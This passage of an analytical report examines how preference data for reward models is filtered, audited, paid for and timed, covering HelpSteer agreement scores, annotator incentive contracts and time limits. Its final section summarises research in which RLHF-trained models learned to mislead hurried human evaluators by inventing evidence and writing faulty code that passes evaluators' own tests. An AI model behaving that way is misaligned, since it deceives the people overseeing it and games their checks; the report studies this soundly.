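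Human review can have the same effect. If two reviewers check each label, and each rejects any choice they disagree with, a label for B survives only if the annotator and both reviewers prefer B. The last row of the table shows this case. Reviewers who reject only clear violations of the guidelines would change the split far less.

#### Agreement after filtering

Wang and colleagues report agreement of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference, which they describe as strong. The measure is the quadratic-weighted version of Cohen's kappa:

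$$\kappa = 1 - \frac{D_{\text{observed}}}{D_{\text{chance}}}$$

$D_{\text{observed}}$ is the average squared distance between two annotators' verdicts on the same item. $D_{\text{chance}}$ is the average squared distance expected if the verdicts were unrelated to the items. A score of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Because the distances are squared, two opposite "much better" verdicts lower the score far more than two opposite slight preferences.

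The researchers credit strict recruitment, removal of under-performing annotators, and the filter. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), which covers the previous dataset in the series, gives an idea of how much the filter contributes because it reports agreement at each step. Agreement between the raw verdicts was 0.489. It rose to 0.843 after NVIDIA kept the three closest verdicts per pair and dropped the 10 per cent of pairs where those still differed too much, then to 0.878 after NVIDIA excluded the pairs whose average rounded to zero, which made up 22 per cent of the samples.

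Filtering inevitably raises kappa because it selects verdicts that are close together. In the 70/30 example, if A appears equally often as Response 1 and Response 2, kappa is 0.16 before filtering and 1 after. The developer could truthfully report perfect agreement on a question where three people in ten strongly disagree with the rest. The raw figure of 0.489 is therefore the better measure of how much annotators agreed, while the filtered figure measures how uniform the training data are.

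NVIDIA excluded some pairs on which annotators sharply disagreed and others on which most of them agreed. Wang and colleagues give an example with verdicts of −3, −1, 2 and 3. The closest three, −1, 2 and 3, span four points, so NVIDIA dropped the pair. That seems reasonable for a developer that wants a single right answer. In another example from the paper, the verdicts were −1, −1 and 1, so two of the three annotators slightly preferred Response 1. The average of −0.33 rounds to zero, so NVIDIA excluded that pair from training too.

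#### Strong feelings

NVIDIA's training method could in principle give more weight to a minority with strong preferences. Standard training ignores the strength of a preference, but Wang and colleagues introduced a variant that multiplies the penalty for each pair by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better". On RewardBench, which tests reward models on pairs where one answer is known to be better, a model trained this way scored 92.7, compared with 91.5 for the standard method. NVIDIA used the variant again for HelpSteer3-Preference.

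Suppose 70 per cent of people slightly prefer A and 30 per cent think B is much better. If NVIDIA trained on every label, A would have a weight of 70 and B a weight of 90, and B would score 0.25 higher. But NVIDIA first filters the labels, replacing the minority's choice with the majority's before applying the weights. With five annotators per pair, A then scores 0.54 higher. The people who cared most lose because they were outnumbered on most panels. The same would happen to the low-income students in the Pell Grant example, even if they had marked their preference as strongly as the scale allows.

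### Two vendors, one filter

A filter based on distance also treats vendors differently if their annotators use the scale differently. In HelpSteer3-Preference, Scale AI's annotators gave firm verdicts and Translated's gave cautious ones. This could be because of how Scale AI trained its annotators, or because Translated's annotators had easier prompts. The code prompts are slight evidence for the first explanation. But Scale AI also labelled HelpSteer2-Preference, where its verdicts cluster around a tie.

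| Labels | Vendor | Source of prompts | Typical verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Scale AI | Older collection | Near a tie |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, general and science | Scale AI | Newer collection | "Better" |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, code | Scale AI | Older collection | "Better" |
| HelpSteer3-Preference, multilingual | Translated | Older collection | Near a tie |

Scale AI therefore doesn't always produce firm verdicts. If training explains the pattern, Scale AI must have changed its training or its workforce between the two projects. The prompts could also explain it, but then code must be an exception, perhaps because annotators judge broken programs more firmly. Both explanations fit all four rows, so the evidence for a vendor effect is weaker than HelpSteer3-Preference alone suggests.

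Whatever the cause, the filter probably exaggerates the contrast. Suppose that with each vendor, two annotators prefer Response 1 and one prefers Response 2. If the firm vendor's annotators score the pair −2, −2 and 2, their scores are four points apart and NVIDIA deletes it. If the cautious vendor's annotators score it −1, −1 and 1, the pair stays in the dataset and its average rounds to a tie. The same disagreement therefore adds a tie only to the cautious vendor's data. Neither pair counts in training, because NVIDIA leaves out ties.

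Among the pairs that do count, the vendor whose annotators give firmer verdicts has more influence. NVIDIA's variant of the formula gives "better" twice the weight of "slightly better", so if a developer pools the two sets of labels, a typical Scale AI verdict affects the reward model more than a typical Translated one. The extra weight is appropriate if Scale AI's annotators saw larger differences, but not if their training only taught them to use stronger words.

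The vendors' agreement scores are also hard to compare. Translated's labels have a kappa of 0.857 and Scale AI's about 0.895. But kappa measures the distance between annotators relative to the spread of all the verdicts, and Translated's combined scores are less spread out, with a standard deviation of 1.7 compared with 1.9 to 2.1 for Scale AI's. Translated's annotators could have been as close to each other as Scale AI's and still have had a lower kappa.

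### The case for filtering

Developers filter because reward models trained on unfiltered data often perform poorly. Wang and colleagues cite earlier tests on the hardest conversational part of RewardBench, where a reward model has to tell a great answer from a good one and random guessing would score 50 per cent. Models trained on Anthropic's 2022 data, the volunteer-made Open Assistant dataset or the first HelpSteer dataset didn't exceed 60 per cent. The same kind of model trained on HelpSteer2 exceeded 80 per cent.

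Besides its different filters, HelpSteer2 has newer prompts and responses from better models. Still, the first HelpSteer dataset did badly even after an entry test, a training course, two human reviews and NVIDIA's own inspection, so tiered review apparently wasn't enough to make a good dataset.

Better evidence comes from experiments that vary only the curation. For *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) collected 40 million preference pairs from public sources and trained reward models on curated and uncurated versions. Adding 12 million uncurated pairs did not improve their initial model, while adding curated pairs kept improving it. In an early version of the project, a small model trained on just 290,000 curated pairs, or 1.8 per cent of the data, beat the best open reward model at the time, which was almost nine times its size.

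Researchers at Skywork also tested which part of the human checking helped. The starting model averaged 71.0 across several benchmarks.

| What the human checkers had | Score | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Only the conversation and the two responses | 71.4 | 0.4 |
| Also a description of the task and guidelines written for that pair | 72.1 | 1.1 |
| Also search engines, AI assistants and a strict protocol | 74.2 | 3.2 |

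Most of the gain came from giving people better information and the means to check facts and run code. A second opinion alone added very little. This supports filtering out verified mistakes, which is different from filtering out people who disagree with the majority.

*Clean First, Align Later* (Yeh and Li, 2025) compared 13 automatic cleaning methods on four preference datasets. Yeh and Li trained the same language model on each cleaned version, then scored its answers with a separate reward model. The most successful method used six existing reward models to judge each pair of answers and removed the pair if most of them disagreed with its label. Flipping the label in such cases, on the assumption that the annotator had got it backwards, usually made things worse.

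| Average score of the trained model's answers | Anthropic 2022 | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No cleaning | 6.00 | 4.11 | 6.32 | 6.51 |
| Remove pairs that most reward models dispute | 7.29 | 4.25 | 8.48 | 6.83 |
| Flip pairs that most reward models dispute | 7.01 | 4.03 | 3.18 | 5.46 |

The improvement was small for HelpSteer2, and eight of the 13 methods lowered its score. NVIDIA had already filtered that dataset, so further cleaning may have removed useful labels along with the remaining errors. Skywork benefited from flipping labels, but only after its pipeline, which included human verification, had marked the originals as wrong.

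This result is also partly circular, because Yeh and Li used reward models to choose which human labels to remove and another reward model to judge whether the outcome was better. They also had GPT-4o compare answers directly, and its ratings generally favoured the cleaned versions, but GPT-4o isn't a human reader either. If existing reward models all tend to score long or cautious answers higher, removing the labels that contradict them would raise the scores whether or not people liked the results.

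Skywork's evidence is less vulnerable to this objection. Many of its benchmarks test whether a reward model recognises correct or safe answers, where a dissenting label is often wrong. But one measures agreement with real people's preferences, and the best model trained only on curated data scored 77.3 on it, compared with 64.2 for the best earlier open reward models. Good curation can evidently help predict what most people like. None of these tests measures how well a reward model reflects the preferences of everyone else, since a model that always picks the answer favoured by 70 per cent of people gets a better accuracy score than one that reproduces the split.

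A developer could filter by the kind of question, dropping outliers on code and factual claims but keeping every verdict on tone. Skywork already has a language model label each pair by how objective and how controversial it is, and human checkers follow different instructions for each type. A filter could use the same labels. NVIDIA's rule is the same for every kind of question, so it treats a dissenting view about how to comfort a nervous speaker the same way as a mistake about who won a football game.

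## Can a quality check tell carelessness from honest disagreement?

When an annotator's label differs from an auditor's, the annotator may have read both answers and disagreed with the auditor, or may not have read them at all, and the label looks the same either way. A company can't tell which happened by examining the finished model, because training pools each person's labels with everyone else's. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues work out how much a company can learn about an annotator's care from spot checks, and how it should pay for care that it can't observe.

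### What a match reveals

The model describes each annotator by one number, $\eta$ (eta), the probability of judging an item carefully. Otherwise, the annotator flips a coin. An auditor, such as a manager or a senior annotator, labels some of the same items, and the company sees only whether the two labels match.

Suppose the annotator, when careful, chooses answer A with probability $p$, and the auditor chooses A with probability $q$. Once we include the coin flips, the annotator chooses A with probability

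$$\eta p + \frac{1-\eta}{2} = \frac{1}{2} + \eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

The labels match if both people choose A or both choose B. Adding the probabilities of those two outcomes gives

$$P(\text{match}) = \frac{1}{2} + 2\eta\left(p - \frac{1}{2}\right)\left(q - \frac{1}{2}\right).$$

If either person is evenly split between the answers, the last term is zero, and careful labels match no more often than random ones.

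Suppose an auditor chooses the sympathetic answer to the panicking presenter 80 per cent of the time ($q = 0.8$). A careful annotator with the same leaning ($p = 0.8$) matches the auditor 68 per cent of the time, and someone flipping a coin matches 50 per cent of the time. A careful annotator who usually prefers the brisk answer ($p = 0.3$) matches only 38 per cent of the time, and would match more often by choosing at random. If every item were like this one, the 75 per cent cutoff that Coyne describes for InstructGPT would exclude all three people, including the one who shares the auditor's taste.

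A match rate well below 50 per cent over many items is evidence of care, because coin flips rarely produce one. But most dissenters probably disagree with the auditor only about some things. Suppose a careful annotator leans the other way from the auditor only on the 30 per cent of items that depend on tone, matching 38 per cent of the time on those and 68 per cent on the rest. The overall match rate is 59 per cent. Someone who shares all the auditor's tastes but flips a coin on half the items also matches 59 per cent of the time. If the company looks only at the total, more checks won't separate the two. Sorting the items by topic could, because the half-careful annotator would match 59 per cent of the time both on tone and on everything else.

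### Why audits need so many items

Audits are inefficient even when nobody dissents. In the example above, a like-minded annotator who is always careful matches 68 per cent of the time, and one who is careful on 80 per cent of items matches 64.4 per cent. With 100 checks, chance typically moves the match rate by nearly five points, more than the 3.6-point difference between them. The company would need about 1,900 checks per person to keep the risk of misjudging either annotator to 5 per cent. Even if it knew that exactly 80 per cent of careful people choose A, and could compare the annotator's labels with that figure directly, it would still need more than 500 checks.

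Liu and colleagues calculate a similar best case for four public datasets, assuming an auditor who knows the true split of opinion on every item. For PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback and the first HelpSteer dataset, the auditor would need to check 100 to 500 items per annotator to bring the errors down to a reasonable level. The fourth, from Skywork, needs far fewer because most of its comparisons are clear. Real auditors don't know the true splits, so they would need more. Liu and colleagues didn't know them either, so they estimated them from reward models for PKU-SafeRLHF and Skywork, from GPT-4's scores for UltraFeedback and from human ratings for HelpSteer.

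If an annotator produces 1,000 labels a week and the company wants a weekly assessment, an expert has to check several hundred of them. A company that can afford this could have the expert do the annotation instead, but someone would then have to check the expert's labels.

### Asking the annotator again

The alternative that Liu and colleagues propose is to slip some items into the annotator's work twice and see whether the labels agree. In their model, the chance of a match is

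$$P(\text{same label twice}) = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\eta(1-\delta)}{2},$$

where $\delta$ (delta) is the probability that an annotator who judged an item carefully will in effect guess when it comes round again. The auditor's taste has dropped out of the formula, so dissenters don't suffer for their opinions. If $\delta$ is 0.02, a fully careful annotator repeats 99 per cent of labels, and one who is careful on 80 per cent of items repeats 89 per cent. About 60 repeated items are then enough to tell them apart, compared with 1,900 audited ones. In the researchers' simulations, the advantage over auditing is largest for PKU-SafeRLHF, where opinion on most items is close to evenly split.

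This result depends heavily on $\delta$, which the paper assumes rather than measures. Its main simulations of pay use 0.02, and a sensitivity test goes up to 0.2. But in the retest from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people chose the same side only 68 per cent of the time after three days. If they were all careful, $\delta$ was 0.64. The formula then gives 68 per cent for a fully careful annotator and 64.4 per cent for one who is careful on 80 per cent of items. Those are the same figures as for the like-minded auditor, so the company would again need about 1,900 checks. It would still treat dissenters fairly, but it would no longer save any checks.

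The retest was small, and it counted a switch to "about the same" as a failure to repeat the choice, so $\delta$ may be lower on tasks that don't allow ties. A shorter gap between test and retest would also produce more matches, but some of them would come from people remembering what they clicked, which would make careless annotators look careful.

The formula also assumes that an annotator who was careful the first time will be careful the second time. If attention lapses independently each time, an annotator with $\eta = 0.8$ is careful both times on only 64 per cent of repeated items. Even without changing their mind, that annotator would repeat only 82 per cent of labels, and a company using the formula would estimate $\eta$ at 0.64. The company could still rank annotators by consistency, but a fixed cutoff would be stricter than it intended.

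Annotators can give inconsistent answers without being careless. Ghafouri and colleagues report that inconsistency persisted among annotators who passed attention checks and were consistent on unambiguous items. A company that docks pay for every changed answer would therefore penalise some people who were paying attention but had no firm preference.

### Careless in a consistent way

Repeated items can't reveal a mistake that an annotator makes the same way each time, such as misreading "helpful", reading the scale backwards, or always picking the longer answer without reading either one. The following comparison assumes that careful annotators never change their minds and that the auditor's preferred answer is the longer one in 60 per cent of pairs.

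| Annotator | Matches the auditor | Matches their own earlier label |
|---|---|---|
| Careful, shares the auditor's taste | 68% | 100% |
| Careful, usually prefers the other answer | 38% | 100% |
| Careful, shares the auditor's taste, reads the scale backwards | 32% | 100% |
| Always picks the longer answer | 60% | 100% |
| Flips a coin | 50% | 50% |

Only the coin-flipper fails the consistency check. The audit flags the person who reads the scale backwards but can hardly distinguish that person from the dissenter, and the person who looks only at length scores higher on it than both. A vendor can easily expose some mechanical rules by swapping the two answers when it repeats an item, because someone who always clicks on the left will then contradict themselves every time. Swapping doesn't expose a preference for length, but a vendor could look for one by checking how often each annotator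 picks the longer answer.

Real careless annotators seem to resemble the rule-followers more than the coin-flipper. In *Balancing Quality and Variation*, Fleisig, Orlikowski and colleagues (2025) looked for datasets that still included known spammers, people whose answers the original researchers had judged worthless. Only two of 22 candidates were suitable, partly because researchers usually lose or delete such answers. One contained safety ratings from 123 people, including 19 spammers. The other was a survey of 207 online workers, including 40 spammers. Most spammers' answers were statistically indistinguishable from everyone else's. The spammers who stood out answered in unusually fixed ways, such as giving the same response to nearly everything.

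Fleisig and colleagues tested three common filters that treat disagreement as a sign of carelessness, including average agreement with other annotators. All three were good at finding simulated spammers who answered at random, but most did badly with those who always gave the most common answer, because that answer matches the majority fairly often. On the real data, the filters worked best when they removed only the lowest-scoring 2 to 4 per cent of annotators. Beyond about 5 per cent, they increasingly removed genuine annotators with unusual opinions, and the average ratings moved away from those of the genuine annotators as a group. On the survey data, no filter classified people more accurately than keeping everyone did.

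Neither dataset contains comparisons of chatbot answers, and the spam labels were the original researchers' judgments. But if the pattern holds for preference data, repeating items would miss the spammers who are easiest to spot in other ways. Fleisig and colleagues recommend also using evidence from outside the labels, such as working time and test questions with known answers.

#### Using what other annotators think

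Honest disagreement is easier to tell from carelessness when several annotators disagree in the same way. In *NUTMEG*, Ivey, Gauch and Jurgens (2025) built a statistical model that estimates each annotator's reliability and a separate correct answer for each group of annotators. They tested it on simulated data with 150 annotators, a fifth of them in a minority group that disagreed with the majority on some items. The model's reliability estimates correlated at 0.81 with the true values, compared with 0.58 for an older model that assumes one correct answer for everyone.

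The simulation favoured the method, since its careless annotators answered at random and its careful ones always agreed with their own group. A vendor would also have to know which groups matter, and sorting people by age or politics might not put those who prefer brisk answers together. Ivey and colleagues suggest vendors could group annotators by their past labels instead, although someone with a very unusual opinion would still look unreliable.

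*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) offers a test that could be run before any of these checks. It estimates whether a labelling task behaves as if it had one shared truth or as if individuals differ systematically. A company could then use auditors for the first kind of task and avoid penalising disagreement on the second. This would help with whole tasks but not with single labels. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) defines an annotation error as a label assigned for an invalid reason, such as sloppiness or a misunderstood instruction. By that definition, two people can choose the same label and only one of them be in error, so comparing labels cannot detect the error.

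### Paying for care

Once a company can check labels, it can tie pay to the results. It still faces what economists call moral hazard, because the annotator decides how much effort to make, while the company bears most of the losses from careless labels and sees only the results of its checks. Liu and colleagues measure how far the company falls short of an ideal in which it could observe $\eta$ and pay for it directly. They assume that annotators dislike both effort and risk. People who dislike risk want higher average pay if some of it depends on luck, and this extra pay accounts for most of the shortfall.

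They compare two simple contracts:

- A threshold bonus adds a fixed sum to the base pay if the annotator passes enough checks, for example 90 out of 100.
- A linear contract pays in proportion to the share of checks the annotator passes.

With $n$ checks, the shortfall shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ under the linear contract, but more slowly, in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, under the threshold bonus. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the shortfall to a quarter of its earlier size under the linear contract, but only to about 44 per cent under the threshold bonus. The researchers also prove that no contract can improve on the $1/n$ rate.

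The threshold bonus does worse because annotators can adjust their effort to it. Suppose the company repeats 100 items and pays the bonus for 90 matches. An annotator who matches 94 per cent of the time misses the bonus about 4 per cent of the time, which is a reason to be a little more careful. If the company repeats 400 items and requires 360 matches, the same annotator misses the bonus less than once in a thousand times and can relax. To maintain the same effort, the company has to raise the threshold, which brings back the risk of missing the bonus through bad luck. Under a linear contract, falling from 97 to 94 per cent always costs the annotator 3 per cent of the maximum variable pay, however many checks there are.

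Earlier economic research had reached the opposite conclusion, that threshold bonuses approach the ideal exponentially fast. But it assumed that workers choose from a limited number of effort levels, such as "careful" and "careless". Annotators can be very slightly less careful, so the newer assumption seems more realistic. The all-or-nothing pay in Mercor's deliverable-based contracts is an extreme case, with the threshold at 100 per cent.

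The mathematics doesn't settle which contract a vendor should use, because it compares only how quickly the two improve as checks are added, and with few checks the constants matter too. A linear contract also gives the company less direct control over the standard of work, according to a follow-up paper from the same group. The difference between the contracts comes from annotators' dislike of risk. If they cared only about average pay, a steep enough linear contract would reach the ideal with a single check, at least if the company could impose large bonuses and fines. That is hard to imagine for people who depend on the income.

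The quality of each check matters as much as the number of checks. Under a linear contract, the shortfall is inversely proportional to the information one check provides about effort. For an annotator who is careful about 94 per cent of the time, the best level in one of the paper's simulations, a repeated item provides about 45 times as much information if $\delta$ is 0.02 as if it is 0.64. The case for paying annotators by self-consistency therefore depends on $\delta$, which has not been measured, as does the case for checking self-consistency at all.

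#### What the bonus teaches a dissenter

The contract theory assumes that more care leads to more passed checks. This holds for repeated items in the model, but not for a dissenter whose pay depends on matching an auditor. Suppose the company pays a dollar per match over 100 items like the presentation example. On average, the careful annotator who shares the auditor's taste earns $68, the coin-flipper $50 and the careful dissenter $38. Anyone who works out what the auditor likes and always chooses it earns $80. The dissenter can more than double their pay by imitating the auditor, and even the like-minded annotator gains $12. If they all did so, agreement with the auditor would rise, and the vendor could easily mistake that for better quality.

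Economists have tried to do without an auditor by using peer prediction, which pays annotators according to how their reports relate to other people's. The payments are designed so that annotators do best by reporting honestly, as long as everyone else does too. *Carrot and Stick* (2024) develops such a scheme for pairwise comparisons, using a bonus and a penalty, and tests it on data about sushi and music preferences. The scheme needs no correct answers, but it assumes that people's preferences follow a common statistical pattern, which may not hold for annotators who know their taste is unusual.

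In *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016) studied settings such as students grading each other's work, where a trusted grader, such as a teaching assistant, can check a few of the grades. They proved that a simpler scheme gives stronger incentives than a large class of peer-prediction schemes while using fewer checks. It pays for agreement with the trusted grader on occasional checks, and unconditionally the rest of the time. The trusted grader can make random mistakes but mustn't be biased. That requirement is reasonable for a factual question, but it isn't clear what an unbiased grader would be for a choice between a sympathetic reply and a brisk one.

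### Gold questions

Gold questions avoid much of this trouble because nearly every careful person gives the same answer. If $p$ and $q$ are both 0.98, a careful annotator matches the answer key 96 per cent of the time, and one who flips a coin matches it 50 per cent of the time. Because these questions test attention rather than taste, an annotator who likes brisk answers passes as easily as one who likes sympathetic ones.

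Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, the follow-up to the contract paper, derive two requirements for test questions. The correct answer has to be certain, because answers to a question that splits people evenly don't show whether an annotator thought or guessed. The questions also have to look like the rest of the work, or annotators will save their effort for them. They recommend using between a few tens and a hundred test questions, because annotators may learn to recognise a smaller set.

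To find suitable gold questions cheaply, they let a reward model choose the pairs it is most confident about, and suggest that experts review the selection. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the reward model agreed with the existing labels more than 90 per cent of the time for the tenth of pairs it was most confident about. But if the reward model's confidence partly reflects length, the longer answer will tend to be marked correct on the gold questions. An annotator who always picks the longer answer could then pass, and a careful one who prefers short answers might lose the bonus.

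The researchers also ran an experiment with 90 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting study participants. Each person chose the safer of two responses in nine pairs. Two of the pairs were tests, and anyone who got both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. Half the participants saw ordinary-looking gold questions as their tests, while the other half saw the same two questions with an instruction to select a particular response.

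| Type of test | Accuracy on the other seven pairs, passed both tests | Accuracy, failed at least one | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold questions | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| Explicit instructions | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

The gold questions separated good annotators from bad ones somewhat better than the other method did. But the two methods differ by about four percentage points, and a single answer out of seven is worth 14, so repeating the experiment could easily reverse the result. People who failed a gold question were still right on about four in five of the other pairs, so a vendor that dismissed them would lose many good labels.

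The other seven pairs also had fairly clear answers, because the researchers needed a way to score them. The experiment therefore can't show whether people who pass gold questions are careful with close comparisons. The theory assumes they are, since $\eta$ is the same for every item. But an annotator can skim two responses, notice that one explains how to commit a crime, and choose correctly. The same annotator might learn almost nothing from skimming two decent answers to a nervous speaker. That person would pass every gold question and guess on the comparisons where annotators' values matter most. Repeating some close comparisons might expose the guessing, but the three-day retest suggests that careful people often change their minds about those too.

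## What do time limits do to annotators' judgments?

An annotator may skim two answers out of carelessness or because there is too little time to read them properly. Vendors commonly measure speed as well as quality. Average handling time is one of the most widely used metrics in data work, according to the German foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung. In the 2025 survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, 69 per cent of data workers had to meet a similar target, called an average estimated time. More than half of these workers said the time was often too short to complete the task accurately.

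Workers who spoke to AWU-CWA and TechEquity gave examples, and the annotator in The Spinoff described another:

| Worker | Task | Time | What happens to slow workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater at the vendor Telus | Check whether a video, which may last three hours, breaks the rules | 5 minutes | Extra time is unpaid |
| Contractor for GlobalLogic | Check facts for Google projects | 5 minutes | The company monitors times closely |
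| Former Outlier worker | Read, grade and comment on an essay-length text | 5 minutes on average | On some projects the task expires unpaid |
| Annotator in The Spinoff | Find an image, then write several prompts and ideal answers about it | Up to 3 hours | The task expires unpaid |

Annotators who have to meet an average time per item can spend two minutes on an easy item and eight on a hard one, which they can't do when a task expires or pays only for its estimated time.

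Staying within the limit may not be enough either. A supervisor told The Spinoff's annotator that the quality of the work was high but that its speed was "being looked on unfavourably". Annotators weren't supposed to use all the available time, and this one never found out what pace to aim for. A GlobalLogic contractor had the same difficulty and worried about whether they were in the middle of the pack or leading it. If a vendor bases its estimates on workers' actual times, workers who hurry to beat one estimate help to lower the next.

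Time pressure sometimes starts with the vendor. One GlobalLogic contractor described a meeting where the person in charge of rating projects for Google said, "You better get your times down or you won't have a job." The reason was that the company had not yet secured the project. A vendor that competes for a contract on speed promises the developer a certain pace before anyone knows how hard the items are.

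Google's instructions to raters once accepted some loss of accuracy. In 2023, raters at the vendors Appen and Accenture sometimes had as little as three minutes to judge an answer from Bard, the chatbot that became Gemini, according to Popular Science's *Google’s AI contractors say they are underpaid, overworked, and ‘scared’*. The guidelines told them to rely on what they knew or a quick web search, and added, "You do not need to perform a rigorous fact check." One training example asked raters to judge Bard's dosage advice for a blood pressure drug. Those rules no longer apply, but in 2025 Futurism reported on a rater who felt pressed to work faster while handling answers about chemotherapy for bladder cancer.

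### More noise, or a different preference?

Hurrying could simply make annotators less consistent. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (2024) uses a standard psychological model of how this happens. In that model, a person gathers noisy evidence about two options and chooses as soon as the evidence for one of them reaches a threshold, $a$. The evidence drifts towards the option the person prefers at a speed $v$, which is higher when the preference is stronger. With the noise scaled to 1, the probability of choosing the preferred option is

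$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2av}}.$$

This is the Bradley-Terry formula again, with a score gap of $2av$. Cautious people have a high threshold, so they choose slowly and consistently. Someone under time pressure has to lower that threshold.

Suppose an unhurried annotator would pick the sympathetic answer to the panicking presenter 70 per cent of the time. To decide in half the time, the annotator has to lower the threshold by about 30 per cent, and would then pick that answer 64 per cent of the time. Deciding in a quarter of the time reduces this to roughly 60 per cent. These times exclude reading, which the model treats as fixed. The reward model still learns the right preference, but learns it more weakly.

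In the model, the evidence favours the same answer throughout, which may not be true when annotators compare chatbot answers. They can see length, headings and a confident tone within seconds, but checking a claim means finding a source and reading it. If the first impression favours the wrong answer, a shorter limit changes which answer they choose.

Suppose one answer is long and confident but gives the wrong dose of a drug, and the other is short and correct. Annotators who check the dose choose the correct answer 90 per cent of the time. The rest judge by appearance and choose it 30 per cent of the time. The correct answer wins 78 per cent of comparisons if 80 per cent of annotators check, 54 per cent if 40 per cent check, and 42 per cent if 20 per cent check. If fewer than a third check, the wrong answer wins most comparisons and the reward model learns to score it higher.

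Annotators can protect their standards by skipping a task. In the survey by AWU-CWA and TechEquity, more than 60 per cent had skipped or escalated tasks because the estimated time was too short, and a third did so frequently every week. Skipping keeps some hasty labels out of the data, but it could also leave the hardest items to the least careful annotators. If half of the annotators in the drug example check doses, the correct answer wins 60 per cent of the time. If half of those careful annotators skip the item because they can't check it in time, that falls to 50 per cent.

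An annotator who doesn't have time to check the facts can still fill in the rest of the form. In a statement quoted by Android Authority, Google said that its raters also "provide valuable feedback on style, format, and other factors". That feedback may be sound, but a problem arises when the annotator must give one overall verdict and has had time to judge only the style.

Time limits should matter most for long answers with checkable claims. The two replies to the presenter take less than a minute to read and contain nothing to look up, so a five-minute limit would hardly affect how annotators judge them. A quick reaction might even be better evidence of what users like, since users skim too.

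### Confident answers with errors

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They had language models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions, with a hidden instruction to respond either cautiously or authoritatively. Crowdworkers then marked each answer for seven kinds of error, and the researchers marked a smaller set themselves to estimate the true error rate. The table leaves out refusals.

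| Style of answer | Factual errors according to crowdworkers | Factual errors according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction about tone | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Judging by the crowdworkers' marks, assertive answers were the most accurate, but the researchers found them the least accurate. The researchers checked only about 60 answers in each style, so their ranking of the styles is uncertain. Cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong. Even so, the crowdworkers clearly missed most of the errors in the assertive answers.

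Inattention doesn't seem to be the reason. The researchers included decoys, answers that belonged to a different prompt, and the crowdworkers rated them lower more than 97 per cent of the time. They also agreed closely about whether an answer was a refusal, with a score of 0.94 out of 1. The score was 0.64 for factual errors, which are usually harder to spot at a glance than a refusal.

Hosking and colleagues don't mention a time limit, but they paid crowdworkers in a way that encouraged speed. Workers received 60 pence for each pair of answers they checked, and the median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour. At that rate, a worker had less than three minutes to read two answers and look for seven kinds of error in each. The instructions also told workers to check facts using Wikipedia or Google. A vendor that pays by the item can therefore end up with hasty judgments even if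 it sets no time limit.

A different group of crowdworkers rated the answers' overall quality, and their ratings correlated at 0.68 with how assertive the answers seemed. This could mean that assertiveness raises ratings, or that people perceive good answers as more assertive. In an earlier part of the study, factual errors lowered overall ratings much less than refusals did. Both results are consistent with annotators relying on what they can see quickly. However, the researchers probably differed from the crowdworkers in knowledge and motivation as well as time, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of hurrying.

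### Models that learn to convince people in a hurry

A model trained on human approval may learn to exploit whatever people fail to check. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested for this by having people judge a model's answers from before and after RLHF.

In one task, the model answered a two-option question about a long passage and argued for its choice. The 35 evaluators, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which option was correct. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,800 words, and a typical adult would need around 16 minutes to read one. In the other task, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it worked. The students could run the program and write their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

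For the reading task, the researchers trained with two different reward models. One had learned from people who judged arguments without a time limit, and the other from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two models. For programming, the reward was passing two simple tests, because a pilot study had found that evaluators usually wrote only two or three simple tests.

| Training reward | Change in how often people approved answers | Wrong answers people accepted, before RLHF | Wrong answers people accepted, after RLHF |
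|---|---|---|---|
| Reading: untimed judgments | +6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading: Chatbot Arena | +9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming: two simple tests | +14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

People approved the trained models' answers more often, although the answers were hardly more accurate. On the reading task, the trained models got better at inventing evidence and at arguing consistently for the wrong option. On the programming task, they wrote faulty code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own tests. One program passed all of an evaluator's tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set.

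The evaluators worked until close to the time limit on both tasks. On the reading task, they used the full three minutes both before and after the model's training. On programs, they spent slightly longer after training, 558 seconds compared with 540, and wrote slightly more tests. They might therefore have caught more errors with more time, but Wen and colleagues didn't test this, because they gave everyone doing the same task the same limit.

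Wen and colleagues note that people often spend only about a minute judging answers on sites like Chatbot Arena. The share of wrong answers people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points with either reward model for the reading task, even though one was trained on untimed judgments. If haste in the training labels were the main problem, that model should have done much less damage. The two datasets also differ in size, subject and format, so this is weak evidence that giving annotators unlimited time wouldn't be enough to stop a model from learning to mislead them.

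When the researchers instead trained models on whether their answers were correct, accuracy improved and people accepted far fewer wrong answers than with the flawed rewards. This training is possible only for tasks like these, where a program or an answer key can check the answer.

### Experiments that change the limit

To measure the effect of a deadline, researchers would have to give people the same items under different time limits and change nothing else. They do not seem to have published such an experiment on preference comparisons. The closest is a pilot in *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022).

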